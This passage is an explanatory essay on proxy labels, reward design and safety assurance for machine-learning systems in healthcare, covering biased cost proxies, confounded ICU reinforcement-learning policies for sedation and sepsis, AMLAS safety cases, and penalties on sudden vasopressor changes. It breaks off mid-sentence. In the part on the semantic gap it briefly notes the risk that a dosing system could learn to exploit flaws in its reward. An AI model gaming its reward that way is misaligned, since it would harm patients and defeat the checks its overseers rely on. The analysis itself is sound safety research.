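Many American health systems use commercial software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. The developers of one widely used product trained it to predict each patient's future health costs, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the product's scores with the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified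 automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

This happened because less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same illness, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). The software predicted costs accurately, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, so anyone who checked its predictions against the bills would have been reassured.

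The researchers then simulated a selection without this bias. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients they were swapping were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the label fixes much of this. The researchers suggested predicting a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and Healthcare Dive reports that a simulation along these lines cut the bias by 84%. A count of conditions is a much better proxy than cost, but it is still a proxy, because people with poor access to doctors have undiagnosed illnesses.

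The programmes are for patients who would benefit most from extra care, and health systems assume that these are the sickest patients. Even a perfect measure of illness would pick the right patients only if that assumption were true. No label in the record measures how much a given patient would benefit, because that depends on comparing the patient's outcomes with and without extra care, and only one of these is ever observed.

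### An accurate label for the wrong question

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that this kind of mismatch is common and usually goes unnoticed. He defines target specification bias as a mismatch between the labels in a dataset and the quantity that decision-makers want to predict. His main example is a 1990s project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

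Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well. But when the team used the same records to train a program that produces readable rules, one of the rules was that having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors worked out that the likely reason was the extra care they gave pneumonia patients with asthma, often admitting them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed the prediction would have given these patients lower priority for care.

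The labels correctly recorded which patients died under the care they received, but the doctors wanted to know which would die if everyone received the same care. In counterfactual notation, the model estimated $P(\text{death})$ for each type of patient, while the decision depended on the probability that $Y(\text{ordinary care})$, the patient's outcome under ordinary care, would be death.

Testing against patient records would not reveal the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward and 6% in intensive care, and doctors send 90% of them to intensive care. Their recorded mortality is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 15$, or 6.9%. Suppose 10% of other pneumonia patients would die on a ward and 5% in intensive care, and doctors send 10% of them to intensive care. Their recorded mortality is 9.5%. A model that predicts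 6.9% and 9.5% matches the records exactly but ranks the two groups in the wrong order for deciding who needs an intensive care bed. A model that predicted the more useful figures, 15% and 10% mortality on an ordinary ward, would score worse on the test.

More records from the same hospital would reflect the same habit of treating asthma aggressively, so adding them would not remove the error. Tal compares it to systematic error in measurement, where repeated readings from a biased instrument agree with each other. A different label, a different accuracy score or a generic fairness test would not reveal the error either. In the cost case, a developer can replace cost with illness, which is a different kind of thing, but death was already the right kind of label for pneumonia. The error came from the conditions under which deaths were recorded.

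Reinforcement learning addresses the counterfactual question by comparing the values of different treatments for the same state, but confounding can distort this comparison too.

Tal recommends that developers and clinicians state what must stay equal in the imagined comparison, then investigate how real care differs from it. This is good advice, but much easier to follow for pneumonia than for sepsis. For pneumonia, "everyone gets ordinary ward care" is a clear enough comparison. A sepsis system chooses doses over several days, so the value of the first dose depends on later treatment, and clinicians would have to agree on what counts as ordinary treatment for the rest of the stay. Tal accepts that patients, physicians and insurers may want different things from the same prediction.

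### Relieving pain and missing later deaths

A proxy can measure exactly what its name says and still end too early. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, tested what happens when a system looks after a patient's pain and ignores whether the patient later dies. They used 47,144 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and trained policies to recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine, drugs that relieve pain or sedate. The reward was

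$$r_t = -\frac{w_p}{T}\cdot\frac{p_t}{p_{\max}} - w_m\, m\, \mathbb{1}[t = T-1]$$

where $p_t$ is the patient's reported pain in hour $t$, $p_{\max}$ is the top of the pain scale and $T$ is the length of the stay in hours. The second term applies only in the last hour, and $m$ is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise.

One policy was trained with $w_m = 0$, so that only pain counted, and another with $w_m$ ten times as large as $w_p$. The data and training method were the same. Both policies were also penalized for departing from the doses that doctors had given, and on average both stayed close to those doses.

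To compare the policies, the researchers scored how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy's recommendations, using the fifth of stays held out of training. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with more deaths (rank correlation +0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with fewer (−0.316).

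The policies differed most in patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy tended to raise opioid doses and hold back propofol, and the joint policy did roughly the opposite. Neither policy was given diagnoses, so both must have inferred how ill a patient was from the other measurements. Both policies would have passed a safety check that measured only their average similarity to doctors.

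These correlations can't show that the first policy kills patients and the second saves them, because confounding could produce both. Suppose opioid doses had no effect on survival, but doctors gave more opioids to sicker patients. Low doses would then correlate with survival in the records, and a policy trained to avoid deaths would recommend low doses. Doctors' doses would match its recommendations more often for healthier patients, so agreement would correlate with survival even though following the policy would save nobody. The pain-only policy recommends doses similar to those that patients with many illnesses already get, so agreement with it could correlate with death for the same reason. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this sort of confounding, describe the effects as modest and call the findings preliminary.

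The pain measure could also make heavy sedation look more comfortable than it was, because a patient too drowsy to answer cannot report pain, and the researchers filled gaps in the record with earlier or estimated values.

The experiment does show that changing one term of the reward changed the treatment recommended for the most fragile patients. That is reason enough to distrust a reward that counts only relief of the symptom. Adding a term for death may not fix the problem, though, because later penalties are discounted. The researchers chose the weights so that avoiding a death would always count for more than any possible relief of pain. But they trained with a discount of 0.99 per hour, so at the first decision in a 15-day stay, the penalty for a death at the end has shrunk from 10 to about 0.27 (taking $w_p$ as 1). That is about the same as the penalty for constant maximum pain throughout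 the stay. In longer stays, pain can outweigh death at the first decision.

### Withdrawal of care in the records

Doctors give opioids to dying patients for comfort, which would link high doses with death even if the drugs did no harm. A dataset of doses and blood tests may not show that the goal of treatment has changed for these patients. Vasopressors raise the same problem in sepsis. When a patient or family decides against further intensive treatment, doctors often stop the drug, and the record shows a very sick patient whose dose goes down.

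Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this the palliative confounder. They note that the share of intensive-care deaths that follow a decision to withdraw treatment ranges from 0% to 84% between studies, so the effect on a dataset could be negligible or very large. They call it "toxic mimicry" when a system learns the pattern as if it were treatment for the illness and recommends less support as a patient gets worse.

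They examined two systems trained on MIMIC-III. One, a Medical Decision Transformer, learns to reproduce doctors' doses from the patient's measurements, past doses and a number representing future rewards. They designed the other, HCT-RL, to resist the confounder. It does not take past doses as input, gives less weight to the most common actions when learning their values, and penalises high value estimates for treatments that are rare in the data.

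The Transformer did better on the usual tests. Its doses were closer to the doctors' (a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742), and its estimated value, calculated from past records, was slightly higher (65.29 against 63.43). Ren and Liao then altered a patient's recorded measurements and looked at how the recommended doses changed, a test they call a counterfactual clinical audit.

The audit aimed at the palliative confounder set each test patient's lactate to a fixed value throughout a 24-hour window, left everything else as recorded, and repeated this for 15 values from low to very high. Sepsis guidelines use high lactate as a sign that a patient needs more resuscitation, so treatment should increase as lactate rises. HCT-RL's treatment increased by about 10% over the whole range, while the Transformer's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and then partly recovered. The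 measure combines fluids and vasopressors into one number, so it does not show which of the two the Transformer cut, although the paper's abstract mentions vasopressors.

Another audit compared how the models responded to lower blood pressure alone and to lower blood pressure with rising heart rate and lactate. A doctor would normally treat the combination more urgently. HCT-RL raised its vasopressor dose more steeply for the combination, while the Transformer responded about the same to both. When the researchers repeated the audit on MIMIC-IV without retraining, the Transformer recommended lower vasopressor doses for the combination than for low blood pressure alone.

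They also added random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, because they thought it should not affect the doses much. The Transformer's doses changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's (0.060 against 0.032, averaged over five training runs). This audit is the least convincing. Kidney failure counts towards the SOFA score and is a good reason to be careful with fluid, so a system that ignored creatinine entirely would not obviously be safer.

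The lactate result is more worrying, but withdrawal of care may not be the cause. Ren and Liao had no labels for patients who had moved to comfort care, so they inferred the explanation from the pattern. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations that hardly any patient has, with extremely high lactate and otherwise normal measurements, and a model can behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. Retraining the Transformer without patients known to have moved to comfort care could test the withdrawal explanation by showing whether the drop disappears. HCT-RL differs from the Transformer in several ways, so its better results do not show which change helped. Ren and Liao ran the lactate audit only on MIMIC-III, and both databases come from the same Boston hospital.

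The direction of the error also depends on how a system learns. A system trained to imitate doctors may copy their decisions to withdraw treatment. If it is instead rewarded for survival, it may attribute deaths to stopping vasopressors, because patients whose vasopressors were stopped nearly always died. It would then overestimate the benefit of continuing aggressive treatment, including for people who are dying anyway. Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn would help in both cases, if the record identified them.

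Using such a system could make the records worse for training later versions. Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment. When they die, the prediction looks correct, and the next version is trained on the records of their deaths.

### When a proxy is good enough

Developers can't measure benefit directly, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on another treatment. They therefore have to choose among proxies, and those that can be measured early have advantages.

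Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA proxies don't coincide with better disease outcomes* makes the usual point that proxy outcomes let a study finish before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Trials that use them also need far fewer patients. A trial needs about 10,000 patients, ten times as many as ARISE FLUIDS enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level. About 800 are enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in a blood test. Early proxies also give a learning system feedback before the end of the patient's record.

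This defence is good when randomised trials of similar treatments have shown that improving the proxy also improves the outcome, and when someone is counting the harms that the proxy omits. Similarly, the FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval based on an early proxy and require further trials afterwards. This only works if the later trials test for clinical benefit, and AJMC reports that researchers who reviewed such approvals in July 2025 wanted the trials to do so more consistently.

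The evidence for a proxy is weaker when a system is free to search, because trials of one drug at ordinary doses provide little information about how the proxy behaves under combinations that doctors rarely use. Keeping a policy close to normal practice reduces this risk, but the two sedation policies were close to normal practice on average and still diverged for the sickest patients. A policy therefore has to be compared with normal practice separately for the patients at greatest risk.

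A lactate reward in sepsis needs support from a set of randomised trials in which the fluid and vasopressor strategies that lowered lactate more also lowered mortality, in patients like those the system would treat. Without such trials, the weight on lactate is a guess about how much a fall in lactate should count relative to a death.

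## Why does the usual safety argument break down?

Safety engineers have a standard way of arguing that an aircraft, train or medical device is safe. They identify the hazards, work out what the whole system must do to control each one, and divide these requirements among its components. They then verify that each component meets its requirements, and argue that the residual risk is acceptable.

The usual safety argument works well for an infusion pump. One hazard is that the patient receives far more of a drug than the doctor ordered, so the engineers might require that the pump never exceed the set rate by more than 5%. They divide this requirement among the motor, the flow sensor and the alarm, test each on a bench, and estimate how often all three would fail together. Every step depends on the rate the doctor set.

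### AMLAS and its six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, adapts this chain to components that learn from data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which system safety requirements apply to the learned component.
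2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and its robustness to varied conditions.
3. Data management: they collect training and test data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Model learning: developers train candidate models and choose one that meets the requirements.
5. Verification: independent testers try the model on data that the developers have not seen, or prove mathematically that it has a required property.
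6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the wider system and check that it still meets the requirements there.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) applies AMLAS to the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. Each stage of AMLAS adds evidence to a safety case for the component, and the whole process requires 34 items of evidence.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car that must stop at stop signs. They first consider how many signs the car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, then braking distances and the camera's frame rate. They conclude that once a sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. The detector must also report a non-existent sign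 in fewer than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second would record about 180 frames in that time. With a 95% detection rate, the detector could miss the sign in nine of those frames, which leaves plenty of sightings to act on.

AMLAS takes the system safety requirements, including the targets for acceptable risk, as an input that domain experts or regulations have to supply. Its argument for the scoping stage explicitly assumes (A1.1) that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified these requirements correctly, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the justification for this assumption to the whole system's safety case. This is sensible for a car, because people who build a sign detector should not have to prove that cars ought to stop at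 stop signs. For sepsis dosing, though, most of the problem is identifying the right requirements, which A1.1 assumes has already been done.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes SACE, York's companion method for the whole system. Before writing requirements, its users define a "safe operating concept", an outline of how the system is meant to stay safe. For a car, this includes giving way to emergency vehicles. For sepsis dosing, it would have to include how to choose a safe dose, so the developers would face the same question one step earlier.

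*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Paterson and colleagues later wrote that the first two stages were "a significant challenge" because both the condition being treated and the hospital setting are so uncertain.

### Hazards without an agreed intention

Engineers often find hazards by looking for deviations from what a system is meant to do. In a hazard and operability study, they take each function in turn and ask what would happen if the system did none of it, too much of it, too little of it, or did it late. For the pump, "too much" means more than the set rate. For a system that recommends fluid, the meaning depends on which guideline the engineers use. For an 80-kilogram patient, 2 litres in the first three hours is too little for the international panel but acceptable to the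 European one, while 2.8 litres is acceptable to the international panel but too much for the European one.

They can avoid this by starting from the harm, since fluid on the lungs is bad whatever anyone intended. But users of AMLAS must also state concrete failure conditions that describe how the component's output could contribute to the harm. Paterson and colleagues mention a safety case for a satellite system that detects wildfires, which centres on only two hazards: missing a real fire and reporting a false one. The AI Clinician has 25 possible outputs, and each could harm some patient, so listing them all as failures would rule out every recommendation the system can make.

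Some hazards appear only once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe software for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The analysts had not included this hazard in their original analysis and had to revisit it. A pathologist can see from the tissue that the map is incomplete. But if a sepsis system gave one type of patient slightly too much fluid, a few more people would die in a group where many die anyway, and no one at the bedside could tell which deaths the system had caused.

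The conventional method still works for ordinary faults. A sepsis system might misread the units of a lactate result and take the value to be nine times higher than it is, or show one patient's recommendation on another patient's screen. Everyone agrees that these are errors, and engineers know how to write requirements that rule them out. McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety methods only need supplementing for autonomous systems, and they are right about faults of this kind.

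### Circular requirements

The next task is to write requirements for the model. For reinforcement learning, McDermid and colleagues give "defining the proper reward function" as an example. A developer might write, "An appropriate reward function shall be defined." A reward function is appropriate if it leads the system to treat patients well, but the requirement was supposed to define good treatment.

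The developer can avoid this circularity by stating numbers, such as the AI Clinician's rewards for survival and death. A tester can then confirm that the program uses them, but someone must still validate the requirement by showing that the numbers are right. Hawkins and colleagues give two common ways to do this. One is a review by domain experts, which won't settle the question if the experts disagree about how much a fall in lactate should count. The other is to simulate a system that meets the requirement and observe the results, but Festor and colleagues point out that sepsis has no high-performance simulator for exploring the limits of safety without endangering patients.

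Another option is to specify a required result instead of a reward. The traditional target in critical care is a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury, which is easy to check. But Habli and colleagues write that it is gradually becoming clear that no single target is right for all patients with sepsis. Blood pressure is also a proxy outcome, and a system could meet the target by giving harmful doses of vasopressor.

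Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question for AMLAS, and say the method needs further work before it suits reinforcement learning. AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the answer the model should give.

### Tests without correct answers

A tester normally compares a model's output with the right answer. Even when a right answer exists, the test result depends on how people establish it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which an unchanged model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced a majority vote of three retinal specialists with a verdict the same three reached by adjudication.

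For sepsis, a tester could treat the doctor's dose as the right answer, but then any improvement on it would count as an error. The tester could use survival instead, but the record shows only how the patient did on the dose they received. Neither approach can show whether a recommendation is right when it differs from the doctor's decision, and those are the recommendations that could make the system worth having. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from past records how patients would do under the system, but it scores the policy as a whole rather than each recommendation.

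Mathematical proof does not solve this either. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a neural network that advises drones on avoiding collisions. Engineers verified that no region of its inputs contained inconsistent alerts. The AI Clinician should be much easier to check, because its policy is a table of 750 states with a recommended pair of doses for each. A computer could test every row against a rule almost instantly, but the tester has no rule for which doses are right.

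Developers do not always connect test scores to safety, even when they can check their software's outputs against right answers. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held workshops with two manufacturers, a very small sample. One makes software that reads mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both judged safety mostly by the accuracy of their software's yes-or-no outputs, and neither had explicitly derived its accuracy targets from the safety requirements of the wider system. Both could at least count errors, because further tests show who had cancer and hospital records show who needed unplanned care.

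### Acceptable risk without a baseline

The last step is to argue that the residual risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for the standard of acceptability: the performance of an existing system, published safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting.

Comparison with an existing system works well for software that decides how urgently patients with retinal disease need a specialist. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test that compared the software with eight specialists. The software labelled 13 urgent cases as routine, and one of the specialists mislabelled 20 that way. The comparison is fair because the test scored both on the same cases, against the same correct answers.

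In sepsis, the existing system is doctors' current practice, which varies. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that recent trials favour neither liberal nor restrictive early fluids. A system that matched practice at a hospital that restricts fluids might look dangerous to doctors at one that gives them liberally. Doctors' error rates are also an unclear baseline. Under the definitions Festor and colleagues chose, about 2.2% of the doctors' recorded decisions were unsafe, but some of those were probably deliberate and right for the patient.

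Published standards offer little help because those for digital healthcare systems assume conventionally written software (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). That leaves the views of clinicians and patients, who disagree about which outcomes matter most.

Even an agreed limit would be very hard to check. Suppose everyone accepted up to one extra death per 1,000 patients. If 15% of patients die under usual care, a trial would need about four million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

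### The semantic gap and its causes

Burton and colleagues attribute these difficulties to the specification gap, which they call the semantic gap. They trace it to three root causes and apply each one to the AI Clinician. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the same gap.

One reason the usual safety argument breaks down is that intensive care is complex and unpredictable. New treatments, bacteria and viruses appear, and patients arrive having had different care. The nurse who controls the drips may depart from the doctor's advice. Burton and colleagues also count the debate over best practice as part of this complexity and unpredictability.

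The usual safety argument also breaks down because the system itself is complex and unpredictable. For the AI Clinician, the cited problems include technical limits, such as its memoryless method, and the risk that it could learn to exploit flaws in its reward.

The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to software. Society has been able to leave the limits of acceptable risk vague because an accountable professional interprets them case by case. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers who hand these decisions to software must interpret the limits at the design stage. The transfer also makes it harder to say who is responsible when a patient is harmed.

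For sepsis, the complexity of the system contributes least to the breakdown of the usual safety argument, since anyone can print the AI Clinician's whole policy. The debate over best practice contributes much more and should count as a separate cause. Driving in a city is extremely complex, but people mostly agree on what a good journey is. A manufacturer that keeps its cars out of snow no longer has to specify how they should behave in it. Limiting a sepsis system to adults with pneumonia in one hospital also simplifies the setting, but experts still disagree about how much fluid those adults should get.

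### Learning moves the problem

Developers can train a machine learning system on examples or rewards without writing down the right behaviour. Burton and colleagues argue that developers must then show that what the system has learned matches what people wanted.

In their example, a vision system gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the object a 26% probability of being human and a 67% probability of being a road sign. The developers never had to define a pedestrian, but they now have to show that such errors will not cause an accident. They can at least look at the frame and see that it contains a pedestrian. If the AI Clinician recommends a vasopressor and no fluid, its developers have no equivalent way to check whether the recommendation is right.

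### The cost of restricting the system

The remedies that Burton and colleagues describe mostly restrict what a system does. Carmakers can limit automated driving to certain stretches of highway in good weather, forbid overtaking, or have the car stop at the roadside when its uncertainty is high. The AI Clinician uses fewer kinds of information than a doctor, represents decisions in a simplified way, and leaves the final choice to the doctor. Burton and colleagues accept that such restrictions may reduce how many lives the system could save.

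A dosing system's recommendation can improve on a doctor's decision only when it differs from what the doctor would have done. If the developers allow only treatments that doctors already favour, they remove many dangerous recommendations but also many useful ones. If they switch the system off wherever experts disagree, doctors will get no recommendation in the cases where they most want help. A restricted system could still help in other ways, for instance by reminding a tired doctor about a patient whose low blood pressure nobody has treated.

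Sepsis treatment also has no safe fallback like a self-driving car stopping at the roadside. Withholding fluids and vasopressors is itself a treatment decision, and it can kill a patient in shock. The system can only stop advising and leave the doctor to continue with usual care.

Burton and colleagues expect car manufacturers to relax the restrictions gradually as evidence accumulates. This is harder for a dosing system, because a system that never departs from normal practice produces no evidence about what happens when it departs.

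### Festor's dilemma

Paul Festor, one of the AI Clinician researchers, has posed a dilemma about writing safety rules for such a system. If the rules fully defined which decisions are safe, doctors would already know what to do and would not need an AI. If the rules are incomplete, following them does not prove that the system is safe.

A complete specification of the right dose for every patient state would make machine learning unnecessary, because it would itself be a table in which ordinary software could look up the dose. A complete specification does not have this effect in every task. Developers know exactly what counts as detecting a stop sign, but they still need machine learning because nobody can write a program by hand that finds signs reliably in millions of pixels.

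Even for dosing, the claim holds only if "safe" means "best". Suppose, with invented numbers, that five doses carry death risks of 35%, 22%, 20%, 21% and 40% for a certain kind of patient. If only the lowest-risk dose counts as safe, anyone who knows which dose is safe also knows which is best. But doctors might know that the 35% and 40% doses are dangerous without being able to rank the other three. They could forbid those two and let a system choose among the rest, where the best dose would save 20 more lives per 1,000 patients than the worst.

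Festor and colleagues rely on this kind of partial knowledge. They argue that, despite the lack of consensus on sepsis treatment, some decisions are "obviously" dangerous, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. The University of York's blog post about the study, *Rewards and reprimands*, recommends the approach for any reinforcement-learning system "provided researchers can define undesirable behaviour". Defining some undesirable behaviour is much easier than defining the best behaviour.

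The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. If doctors in the example knew only about the 40% dose, the 35% dose would pass every check. A safety case built on such rules can support the claim that the system avoids the listed dangers, but it needs other evidence that the list covers enough dangers.

### The comparison with drug approval

Medicine has long managed without the kind of specification engineers want. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Regulators approve a new drug on evidence, usually from randomised trials, that patients who take it do better on average than patients who do not, and that the harms are tolerable. They do not require anyone to specify the correct treatment for every patient.

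A sepsis policy could go through the same process. Researchers would randomly assign patients to care with or without the system and count the deaths in each group. The control group would provide the missing baseline for acceptable risk, and the comparison between groups would make up for the lack of correct answers. Jia and colleagues call randomised trials the "gold standard" for effectiveness research in healthcare, and cite a trial of a machine-learning tool for predicting severe sepsis that found shorter hospital stays and fewer in-hospital deaths. If a trial is enough for a drug that can kill people, the problem may be that engineers are applying a template designed for brakes and pumps to treatment decisions, which it doesn't fit.

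The usual reply is that a drug is a fixed substance, whereas a policy gives a different intervention for each patient state. A trial of the AI Clinician with 1,000 patients and 18 decisions each would produce 18,000 decisions, an average of 24 for each of the 750 states. Some states would come up far less often, and a few might never come up. The trial could show that the policy works on average but would provide little evidence about most of its individual recommendations.

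Such an average can hide serious harm. Suppose 15% of patients die under usual care. The system cuts this to 13% for 95% of patients but raises it to 35% for the other 5%, who have an unusual combination of problems. Overall mortality falls to 14.1%, so the system would outperform usual care in a large enough trial. If the developers found the bad recommendations and switched the system off for those patients, mortality would fall further, to 13.1%.

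The reply is right about this danger but exaggerates the difference between drugs and policies. Drugs also affect patients differently, and medicine already tests policies. For example, ARISE FLUIDS compared two strategies for giving fluids and vasopressors, and in both, doctors adjusted the treatment to the patient. But those strategies were simple enough for a doctor to understand and to override when they clearly did not suit a patient. A doctor would find it much harder to judge one row of a 750-row table.

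A policy is also less fixed than a pill, even if nobody changes the software, because its advice depends on how a hospital keeps its records. If a hospital measures lactate less often, the policy may assign the same patient to a different state and recommend a different treatment. Hawkins and colleagues mention a similar problem with models that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The predictions were highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admitting patients there.

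Besides running large trials, drug developers test for toxicity before giving a new drug to many patients. An approved drug also comes with a partial specification, in the form of dose limits and a list of people who should not take it. A sepsis system needs similar groundwork, because patients in a trial could be harmed if doctors follow bad advice. Jia and colleagues therefore put hazard analysis and safety requirements before any clinical trial, along with a possible period of "silent mode" in which the system runs but nobody uses its results.

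## Is it enough to forbid the treatments known to be dangerous?

Doctors who disagree about the best dose for a patient with sepsis can still agree that some doses would be reckless. This kind of agreement is the basis for a partial specification, a set of conditions that rules out some behaviour without defining the best behaviour. Two studies, published in 2021 and 2022, laid the groundwork for assuring sepsis systems this way. In each, the researchers identified some dangers, counted how often they occurred under a learned policy, and retrained the policy to make them less frequent.

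### Looking for hazards with guidewords

Jia and colleagues began their 2021 study with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of the hazard and operability study adapted for software. Analysts check each step of a process against five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. A team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied the guidewords to vasopressors and found six hazards:

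- Omission: the patient gets no vasopressor.
- Commission: the patient gets one unnecessarily.
- Late: the vasopressor is delayed.
- Incorrect: the patient gets the wrong vasopressor, the wrong dose, or a sudden change between two consecutive doses.

The team left out "early" because researchers were still investigating whether earlier vasopressors help. That was reasonable, and five years later the ARISE FLUIDS trial still did not establish whether early treatment reduces or increases deaths. But the team kept "late", which has meaning only relative to a right time, and that time is hard to define exactly if nobody knows when a vasopressor is too early.

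The team then worked backwards from each hazard to its causes. They listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, including a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation and test results from the wrong patient. Five concern the design of the learning system. In another, the system recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

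### Limiting sudden changes of dose

The level of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, halves in the body within seconds or minutes. Cutting the dose sharply can therefore make blood pressure collapse, and raising it sharply can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Doctors normally change the dose gradually. The team's main requirement, R0, was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice".

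The team tested a neural-network policy adapted from a 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues. Like the AI Clinician, it chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. Its five vasopressor levels have median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and doctors usually consider anything above 0.5 high. The team counted a change of more than 0.75 in one step as sudden, so only a change from no vasopressor to the top level, or the reverse, qualified.

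In the records of 2,160 test patients, doctors made at least one such jump for 60 (3%). The original policy made at least one for 756 (35%).

The team changed two things. They gave the network a new input, the change in dose relative to the previous one, so that it had some information about what the patient had been receiving. They also added a third term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

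$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\right] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{\text{thresh}}, 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75, 0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term pulls $Q$, the network's estimate of a treatment's value, towards a target calculated from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. The second term was part of the original design and discourages extreme estimates. In the new term, $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous dose. This term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

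The retrained policy made sudden jumps for 170 patients (8%), down 77.5% from the original policy, and the team concluded that it met R0.

Because the team made both changes at once, it is unclear which of them helped. The new input may account for much of the improvement. As printed, the penalty depends only on which dose has the highest estimated value. A tiny adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which dose that is, so the penalty would give ordinary training no signal about which way to adjust. The team also describe the penalty as applying to the value estimates themselves, which would work, so their program may differ slightly from the formula.

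### Is 8% close to 3%?

R0 requires a rate "close" to that of clinicians but sets no numerical limit, so whether the policy meets it depends on who is judging. The retrained policy made sudden jumps for 8% of patients, compared with 3% for the doctors. That is nearly three times as many patients, or about 51 more per 1,000, and the sample is too large for chance to explain the gap. The policy would have passed a limit of 10% and failed a limit of 5%. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021), a thesis that includes the same study, describes the aim as bringing the rate "closer to" that of clinicians. The policy clearly did that, but a closer rate is not necessarily close enough to meet R0. A limit chosen before the test would have made the requirement checkable.

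The 0.75 threshold also allows large increases. At the median doses, moving a patient from the lowest non-zero vasopressor level to the highest raises the dose nearly twentyfold, but the rise is 0.746 and so does not count as sudden.

The four-hour steps also make the measurement less precise. If a nurse raised the dose from zero to 0.8 in small increments over two hours, the records could show a jump. The test also uses patient states that resulted from the doctors' doses, so it does not measure how often the policy would make jumps if doctors followed its advice. Even if the policy and the doctors both made jumps at a rate of exactly 3%, there could be a problem if the policy made them in different patients.

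A more basic objection is that the project uses current practice as a standard while trying to improve on it. Jia and colleagues themselves cite evidence that doctors' use of fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because R0 concerns only one feature of practice, and the short life of noradrenaline in the body is a good independent reason for it. The policy can still recommend quite different doses from the doctors if it reaches them gradually. But the doctors' 3% is only a rough guide to the right rate, since some of their 60 jumps may have been correct responses to an emergency and others mistakes. Intensive-care specialists could provide a better standard than the overall rate by reviewing the doctors' 60 cases and the policy's 170 and judging which jumps were justified.

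### The safety case from top to bottom

Jia and colleagues set out their safety case as a diagram in which each claim splits into narrower claims until evidence supports them. A diamond marks a claim that they have not yet developed. The argument runs as follows:

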